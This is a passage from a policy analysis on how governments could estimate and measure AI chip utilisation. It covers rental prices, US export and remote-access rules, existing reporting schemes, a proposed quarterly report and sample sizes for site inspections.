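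These prices also come from a mostly non-Chinese market, and American export controls partly exclude Chinese buyers from it. In March 2026, Alibaba's cloud business announced price increases of 5 to 34% on AI chips, including those of its subsidiary T-Head. The increases fit the other signs of scarcity at China's large technology companies, but they are weak evidence about local centres whose chips few customers want.

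By the autumn of 2026 rents outside China were higher still. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported, using data from the price tracker Ornn, that rents had risen since January by 35% for the H100, 120% for the newer B200 and 160% for the H200. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year. Owners who can still rent out old chips at a profit are less likely to retire them, which supports leaving retirements out of supply-side counts.

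The level of rents is less certain than their direction. In mid-October, an index of transactions stood at $2.74 an hour for the H100, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The advertised figure came from only 36 listings. An analyst who compared an advertised price from one month with a transaction price from another could infer a rise or fall of more than a fifth when rents had not changed.

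The market then turned, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of Nvidia hardware. In one way, a surplus reveals more about utilisation than a shortage does, because chips that nobody rents or uses are certainly idle. If 10% of chips were idle for this reason, utilisation could not exceed 90%. A sold-out market does not set a similar minimum.

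Rental prices can fall even when chips are doing more work in total. If the number of chips grows by 50% and the work by 40%, the average chip is 7% less busy and rents will probably fall. An analyst who took the fall to mean shrinking demand, and cut the workload estimate to match, would conclude that the chip stock had shrunk when it had grown.

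## Should governments measure utilisation directly?

Token counts, electricity and rents are all proxies for utilisation, which chip owners already have data on or could easily measure. A government can order companies on its territory to report this data. Whether it should do so depends on the decision it needs to make, because some decisions need only a count of chips.

### The decisions and what they need

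In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs export controls, began reviewing applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Under the new rule (Federal Register, 2026), a seller's shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half its shipments of that chip to US customers. BIS can enforce this cap with sales records. But it also wants to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's, and for that it needs an estimate of China's whole chip stock. To predict what extra chips would allow China to do, it also needs to know how many of the existing chips are already in use.

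A newer rule covers chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that gives Chinese companies access to a significant amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that at about 750 H100s.

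The threshold depends only on capacity. A company that rents 800 H100s and keeps 10% of them busy is above it, while one that rents 700 and keeps them all busy is below it, despite doing almost nine times as much computing. Counting capacity makes the rule easier to enforce, since a contract states how many chips the customer has rented. However, the effect on China depends on how heavily the chips are used. Cutting off the 1.2 million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad would remove 0.96 million H100e of work if those chips are 80% busy, but only 0.36 million if they are 30% busy.

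Governments that plan their own infrastructure face a similar problem. The evidence annex to the UK's Compute Roadmap (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology [DSIT], 2025) includes forecasts by the consultancy McKinsey. In the central forecast for 2030, British data centres supply 3.3 GW of computing and users need 6.3 GW. AI accounts for 2.7 GW of the 3 GW shortfall.

The annex measures supply and demand by the power the hardware needs, and treats 1 GW as about a million high-end GPUs. It gives no utilisation rate for the fleet. For business use, McKinsey forecast how much companies would spend on generative AI and converted that spending into power using an operating cost per watt. The spending also pays for idle hours, so the conversion contains a utilisation rate that readers cannot see or change.

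A modest change in that rate could greatly affect how much power AI needs. DSIT expects traditional computing to grow by 6% a year to 2.4 GW in 2035. That implies about 1.8 GW in 2030, leaving 4.5 GW for AI. If the forecast implies that AI chips are busy 40% of the time, raising the rate to 50% would let 3.6 GW do the same work. The difference of 0.9 GW is a third of the AI shortfall.

Electricity planners also need the rate, to estimate how much energy the chips will use. Suppose a group of chips draws 1 GW at full load and, like the B300s described earlier, 13.5% of that when idle. The chips use 2.7 TWh a year if they are busy 20% of the time and 6.5 TWh if they are busy 70% of the time. The grid connection must be able to carry 1 GW in both cases, because all the chips may be busy at once.

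A government can measure the utilisation of public computing by reading the counters on its own machines. DSIT supports a twentyfold expansion of Britain's public AI computing, and notes that an AI cluster run by the country's research funder was oversubscribed by 350%. Researchers are waiting to use the cluster, but its GPUs may still be underused, as Princeton's were.

Forecasters of national AI capability need to know both the chip stock, which limits how large a training run a country could attempt, and the idle share, which shows how much more AI work it could do before new chips arrive. The China AI Power Report Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require the secretaries of commerce and state to assess China's chips, data centres and computing capacity every year for three years. The Siasat Daily's *US senators target China tech loopholes* reports that a House committee approved its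 version of the bill by 47 votes to none in January 2026. Officials writing those assessments would face the same choice of utilisation rate as Corvino, unless intelligence agencies have better evidence.

### What 500,000 more chips would add

The table compares two cases for a hypothetical country that has 2 million H100e and is about to acquire another 500,000. In the first case its existing chips are 20% busy, and in the second they are 70% busy. Both cases assume that daily peaks and repairs prevent any fleet from being more than 80% busy on average.

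| | Existing chips 20% busy | Existing chips 70% busy |
|---|---|---|
| Work done now | 0.4 million H100e | 1.4 million H100e |
| Most the existing chips could do | 1.6 million | 1.6 million |
| Possible growth without new chips | 300% | 14% |
| Most the country could do with 500,000 more | 2.0 million | 2.0 million |
| Possible growth with the new chips | 400% | 43% |

If demand doubles, the country with 20% utilisation needs 0.8 million H100e of work, which its existing chips can do, so the new chips add nothing that year. The country with 70% utilisation needs 2.8 million, more than it can do even with the new chips, so it uses them fully and gains 0.4 million H100e of work. An American official deciding on a licence would probably think the same sale matters much more in the second case.

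This assumes that all chips are interchangeable. If the idle chips are H20s and the new ones are H200s in a single cluster, the first country could gain a lot of training capacity even though it has plenty of spare capacity for serving. An official would therefore want the utilisation rate for each type of chip.

The example also assumes that the official knows the size of the stock. Suppose instead that the only available figure is the amount of work the chips do, 0.4 million H100e. At 20% utilisation, the stock would be 2 million, and the sale would increase it by 25%. At 70%, the stock would be 0.57 million, and the sale would increase it by 88%. So a higher utilisation rate makes the new chips look more important in both versions of the example.

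### Capacity against use

A security planner could reply that the difference between 20% and 70% utilisation hardly matters, because in a crisis a government could order companies to stop ranking videos and use their chips for military research. The country would then have 2 million H100e available in either case, and the new chips would raise that total by 25%. On this view, a government should spend its money on counting a rival's chips and ignore how busy they are.

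The argument is convincing for chips that are already running, since DeepSeek moves machines between serving and other work every day. It is less convincing for chips in storage, which may need months to install, or for a few hundred chips in each of several cities, which cannot work as one training cluster. A planner needs to know how many chips could start work within days, months or only after new construction. A count by stage (delivered, installed, powered) shows this better than a utilisation rate.

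Utilisation matters more for longer-term questions, such as whether a sale will speed up a country's AI industry over the next two years. In peacetime, companies respond to their own shortages, so a company that already has suitable chips sitting idle has less to gain from buying more.

### What a measurement would settle

Utilisation and throughput are the least certain inputs in a demand-side estimate. Corvino's range of 10 to 30%, read as the busy share, implies a stock of 0.9 to 2.7 million H100e. A survey that found 20%, plus or minus five percentage points, would narrow this to between 1.1 and 1.8 million. Errors in the workloads would remain, but they would no longer be combined with a guess about idle chips. If operators also reported how many tokens they served, governments could calculate their throughput.

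More modelling is unlikely to narrow the range of utilisation estimates as much as direct measurement would. Analysts already have the public token totals, power estimates and rents, and most of the range is consistent with them. A survey of about 100 sites would be relatively cheap. If two inspectors spent a week at each site, the visits would take about four person-years.

A measurement of utilisation would soon be out of date, because workloads and chip stocks are both growing fast. A government would therefore need regular reports, with inspections to check some of them.

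An inspector who can read a data centre's counters can also count its chips, so a government surveying its own data centres doesn't need to estimate the stock by dividing computing work by utilisation. That method is mainly useful for estimating a rival's stock, because inspectors cannot enter the rival's data centres.

A domestic survey could still help with foreign estimates by letting analysts test the method. They could estimate the home stock from tokens, published training runs and an assumed utilisation rate, then compare the result with the survey's count. If the estimate was three times too high, they would have reason to distrust a similar estimate for China and could look for the step that went wrong. Nobody has been able to test Corvino's method in this way. The home rate would be a poor substitute for China's, since the two fleets differ in chips, customers and stockpiling.

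### Access, secrecy and gaming

American inspectors cannot survey data centres in China, but the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, roughly a fifth of their supply, are easier to monitor. Host governments could require data-centre operators to report how many hours these chips are busy, and the United States could make such reports a condition of export licences. The utilisation rate from these reports would probably be too high for China as a whole, because companies pay for rented chips by the month or year and have a reason to use them, while the local centres inside China include many chips that few customers want.

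Restricting remote access could also reduce what American officials can learn. Tan (2026) notes in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that cloud providers can technically monitor their customers' workloads, although they generally say they don't. American law also lets intelligence agencies collect information from US cloud providers about foreigners abroad. If the November rule pushes Chinese companies back onto chips in China, the agencies will lose some of this access, though how much they learn from it now is not public.

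Companies have good reasons to keep their figures secret. Competitors could use chip counts and busy hours to work out how much spare capacity a company has and, if they also had its token totals, roughly what each token costs to serve. ChinaTalk asked the big American cloud providers for a much less revealing figure and got no answer.

Statistical agencies deal with such concerns by keeping individual answers confidential and publishing totals. That works less well when a few companies dominate. If two companies hold most of a country's chips, each can subtract its own figures from the total and learn a good deal about the other. An agency might have to publish a range, or delay the figures for a year, which would make them less useful because utilisation changes so fast.

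Operators could also manipulate what they report, as xAI staff allegedly did by rerunning finished tests. Operators in China have a clear motive, because the government restricts new construction where utilisation is low. The easiest method is to run a kernel that does almost nothing, which makes the GPU's utilisation counter read 100%. A power meter would reveal this, because a GPU running such a kernel draws little more power than an idle one.

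Operators could inflate their utilisation figures by running useless arithmetic at full power, which can be hard to detect. A B300 draws about 865 W more when computing than when idle, so faking three months of continuous work takes about 1,900 kilowatt-hours per GPU, or about $150 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. An operator might well pay that if its next building permit depended on the figure. Inspectors could compare busy hours with customers' bills, but a company running its own models has no outside customers to bill. The simplest protection is to collect the figures only for statistics and attach no reward or penalty to them.

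### What existing schemes record

China's national computing platform has the widest coverage. It monitors 1,129 facilities and can assign work to 110,000 PFLOPS, according to Global Times (2026). The facilities are at most about a sixth of the country's licensed computing centres but hold over 60% of its computing power, so most of them must be large. The 110,000 PFLOPS are about 7% of the official total for AI computing power at the end of 2025. To assign work to those machines, the platform needs data on which are free. It is unclear whether it logs how busy the others are.

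American rules focus on customers. The January rule requires applicants for H200 licences to list remote users who are based in China or several other countries, or whose parent companies are. The buyer of the chips must also screen its own customers. The November rule extends such checks to foreign data centres, which must find out who owns or controls the companies that rent from them. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

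The checks can show who rents the chips, but not how busy they are. According to Tan, INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. If they were B200s, each worth about 2.5 H100e, the contract covered about 5,750 H100e, more than seven times the new threshold. A customer check would reveal the contract, but not whether INF Tech trained models day and night or left most of the chips idle.

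Customer checks can also fail. Tan points out that a customer can hide behind a shell company or split its training between data centres. He adds that BIS already struggles to enforce its rules on hardware, so the work would fall largely on cloud providers.

The November rule will improve the count of chips by requiring sellers to report each transaction monthly if they use an exemption for American-owned companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to the National Law Review, the reports must include the product, quantity, computing power, date, parties and their parent companies. These reports would help supply-side analysts if BIS published totals, but they don't cover what happens to the chips after delivery.

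The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise companies that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over such services. Companies might therefore challenge the rule in court.

The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled items over a network (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The House of Representatives has passed it, but the Senate had not by mid-November 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. IAPS, an American think tank, argues in its brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate's version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. The bill deals with who may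 use chips, so a utilisation survey would need a separate requirement.

NDTV Profit reports that Nvidia will no longer sell to buyers who rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies. To apply this rule, Nvidia needs allocation data showing what share of a buyer's GPUs each customer has rented and that customer's nationality. It does not need to know whether customers use the GPUs they rent.

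Energy rules come closer to measuring use. The European Union's Delegated Regulation 2024/1364 requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power demand to report that demand and the energy their IT equipment used, among other figures, every year. An analyst can calculate a load share from these two figures, then convert it into a utilisation rate by allowing for idle power.

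However, the European figures combine AI chips with ordinary servers, and the EU publishes them only in aggregate. A yearly average also doesn't show changes between quarters. If operators reported AI halls separately, the scheme would give a rough utilisation rate at little extra cost.

The US Energy Information Administration collects energy data from a sample of commercial buildings, but its survey was not designed to measure how busy processors are. In early 2024 the agency used an emergency procedure to order cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use, but a mining company and an industry group sued. Within weeks the agency dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received. A survey of AI data centres would need a firmer legal basis and time for public comment.

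Malaysia, which hosts many of the chips that Chinese companies rent, may soon collect a more useful combination of data. According to The Vanguard USA, the country's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. An analyst with both figures for one site could estimate the full-load power of its chips and compare that with the site's reported power use to work out how heavily they run.

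The OECD has come closest to asking governments for the right information. Its blueprint counts both availability and use as part of national capacity, and suggests that governments ask whether existing supply differs from available supply. But these are recommendations, and many organisations would have to start measuring their capacity. In a survey for the blueprint, only 27% of respondents said they measured their AI computing capacity, while 31% had no metrics for it.

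The technical part is easier, because chip makers already provide monitoring software. Nvidia's Data Center GPU Manager reads the busy counter, SM activity and power draw of each GPU. In December 2025 the company announced an optional service that lets customers monitor utilisation and power across a fleet. Governments don't normally see these data, but they could require owners to report quarterly totals without giving officials access to the machines. Officials would still have to check that the counters on chips from Huawei and other makers measure the same thing as Nvidia's.

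| Scheme | Status in late 2026 | Chips | Customers | Power | Actual use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's national platform | Operating | Computing capacity | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear, but probably availability at some sites |
| US rule on H200-class sales | Took effect in January | Yes, units shipped | Yes | No | No |
| US remote-access rule | In force since 19 November | Yes, for some sales | Yes | No | No |
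| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House only | No | Yes, if BIS issues rules | No | No |
| Malaysian disclosure | Announced | Yes, imports | Unclear | Yes | No |
| EU Regulation 2024/1364 | Adopted, yearly reports | No | No | Yes | No |
| US energy survey of buildings | Periodic | No | No | Yes | No |
| OECD blueprint | Recommendation | Proposed | Proposed | Proposed | Proposed |
| Nvidia's monitoring software | Available to owners | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

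### A minimal quarterly report

Zheng proposed at the Shanghai conference that operators report installed, allocated and productive chips separately. This is a good starting point, but a useful report also needs to count chips that are not yet installed and include energy use as a check. The next table shows such a report for a hypothetical site with 10,000 H100s, using 2,190 hours per quarter.

| Item | Reported figure | What it gives |
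|---|---|---|
| Chips delivered but not installed | 1,000 | |
| Chips installed without power | 500 | |
| Chips ready to run | 8,500 | Installed base: 85% of the stock |
| Allocated chip-hours | 14.9 million | Allocation rate: 80% of the installed base |
| Busy chip-hours | 9.3 million | 50% of the installed base, 42.5% of the stock |
| Energy used by the AI servers | 14.0 gigawatt-hours | A check on the busy hours |

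The operator would fill in the first three rows separately for each model of chip, so that a statistician could convert them into H100e. Allocated and busy hours also need this breakdown, because without it a fleet with busy H20s and idle H200s would look the same as one with idle H20s and busy H200s.

The rule would have to define a busy hour. The simplest definition is an hour in which the GPU's busy counter reads 100%, with lower readings counted in proportion. This overstates how hard the chip is working, but it matches the chip-hours in demand-side estimates better than MFU does. Adding average SM activity would help identify chips that the counter records as busy but that are doing little work. Officials might also ask what share of allocated hours went to customers with foreign parent companies, since that would show how much of the work belongs to another country.

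The energy figure makes false reports riskier. Suppose each chip, including its share of the server, uses 1.2 kilowatt-hours in a busy hour and 0.3 in an idle one. The ready chips at this site were busy for 9.3 million chip-hours and idle for another 9.3 million, so they used 14.0 gigawatt-hours. If the operator had claimed that 16 million of those hours were busy, the servers should have used 20.0 gigawatt-hours. An inspector would only need to look closely at sites where the reported hours didn't match the energy used.

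Quarterly reporting is a compromise between monthly figures, which would cost more and reveal more to competitors, and yearly figures, which would often be out of date by the time they were published.

### How many sites to inspect

A government that doesn't want reports from every operator can use a sample. For a national mean that is accurate to within a chosen margin 95% of the time, the number of sites is approximately:

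number of sites = (1.96 × standard deviation ÷ margin)²

The standard deviation measures how widely utilisation varies between sites. Nobody knows it for China, but published rates for individual sites and operators range from below 20% to above 80%, which makes 25 percentage points a reasonable guess. For a margin of five points:

(1.96 × 25 ÷ 5)² ≈ 96 sites

The number of sites to sample depends heavily on the guess for how much utilisation varies between sites. A standard deviation of 15 points would require about 35 sites, and one of 35 points would require about 188. In the worst case, half the sites are completely idle and half completely busy, which gives a standard deviation of 50 points and requires 384 sites. A pilot survey of 20 or 30 sites would give a better estimate of the standard deviation.

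The sample can be smaller when it covers a large part of the total. China had about 500 operating AI computing centres in June 2026, so if the standard deviation were 25 points, a sample of 81 instead of 96 would be enough.

Inspecting many chips at a few sites is no substitute, because chips in the same building share customers, software and managers. Suppose the correlation between chips at the same site is 0.3, on a scale where 1 means that they always behave alike. A sample of 100 chips at each of ten sites then gives about as much information as 33 chips chosen independently across the country:

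1,000 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.3) ≈ 33

These calculations give every site the same chance of selection, so they produce the average rate per site, but a demand-side estimate needs the average rate per H100e. In the earlier invented country, where 10 of the 100 sites held 60% of the capacity, the average site was 24% busy but the national rate was 44%.

An agency can correct for this afterwards by weighting each site's rate by its capacity, but a small sample might miss the large sites. If inspectors chose 20 of the 100 sites at random, there would be about a 10% chance that they visited none of the 10 large ones. They would then have no data on 60% of capacity, which weighting could not fix.

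Sampling in proportion to capacity avoids the problem. Each draw selects a site with a probability equal to its share of the national H100e, so a site with 6% of the capacity is six times as likely to be chosen as a site with 1%. The plain average of the selected sites' rates is an unbiased estimate of the national rate. For this, the agency needs a list of sites with their approximate capacities. China's platform presumably has one for the sites it monitors. Elsewhere, agencies could compile a rough list from planning permits, grid connections and satellite images.

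It is more efficient still to inspect every large site and sample the small ones. In the invented country, the 10 large sites would then contribute no sampling error. The small sites hold 40% of the capacity, so an error of 12.5 points in their average shifts the national rate by only five points. If their standard deviation is 20 points:

(1.96 × 20 ÷ 12.5)² ≈ 10 small sites

The agency could therefore reach its target with about 20 inspections, but it should make a few more because the formula underestimates the number needed when the sample is this small. The OECD suggests grouping a country's AI systems by class of performance, and those groups would be suitable here.

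Inspectors should examine each site's records for a whole quarter, since a single visit would show only whether the chips were busy at that hour. They could take readings during a visit to check that the records are genuine.

A five-point margin of error in utilisation causes a larger error in the estimated chip stock when utilisation is low. At 50% utilisation, the true stock could be roughly 10% lower or higher than estimated, while at 20% it could be 20% lower or 33% higher. Reducing the margin to two points would require measuring about 600 sites by the simple formula, or 273 after correcting for China having only 500 sites.

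Refusals could distort the estimate more than sampling error. If companies with 30% of the capacity don't answer, and their utilisation is 20 percentage points higher than everyone else's, the survey's national rate will be six points too low. A larger sample would not reduce this error. The survey would therefore have to be compulsory for the largest companies, which hold most of the capacity and have the most reason to keep their utilisation secret from competitors.

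A survey of data centres also misses chips that have never reached one. Suppose it finds that installed chips are 50% busy, with a margin of error of five percentage points. If 60% to 90% of the stock is installed, utilisation across the whole fleet could be anywhere from 27% to 50%. The agency would need the same companies' purchase and warehouse records to narrow that range.
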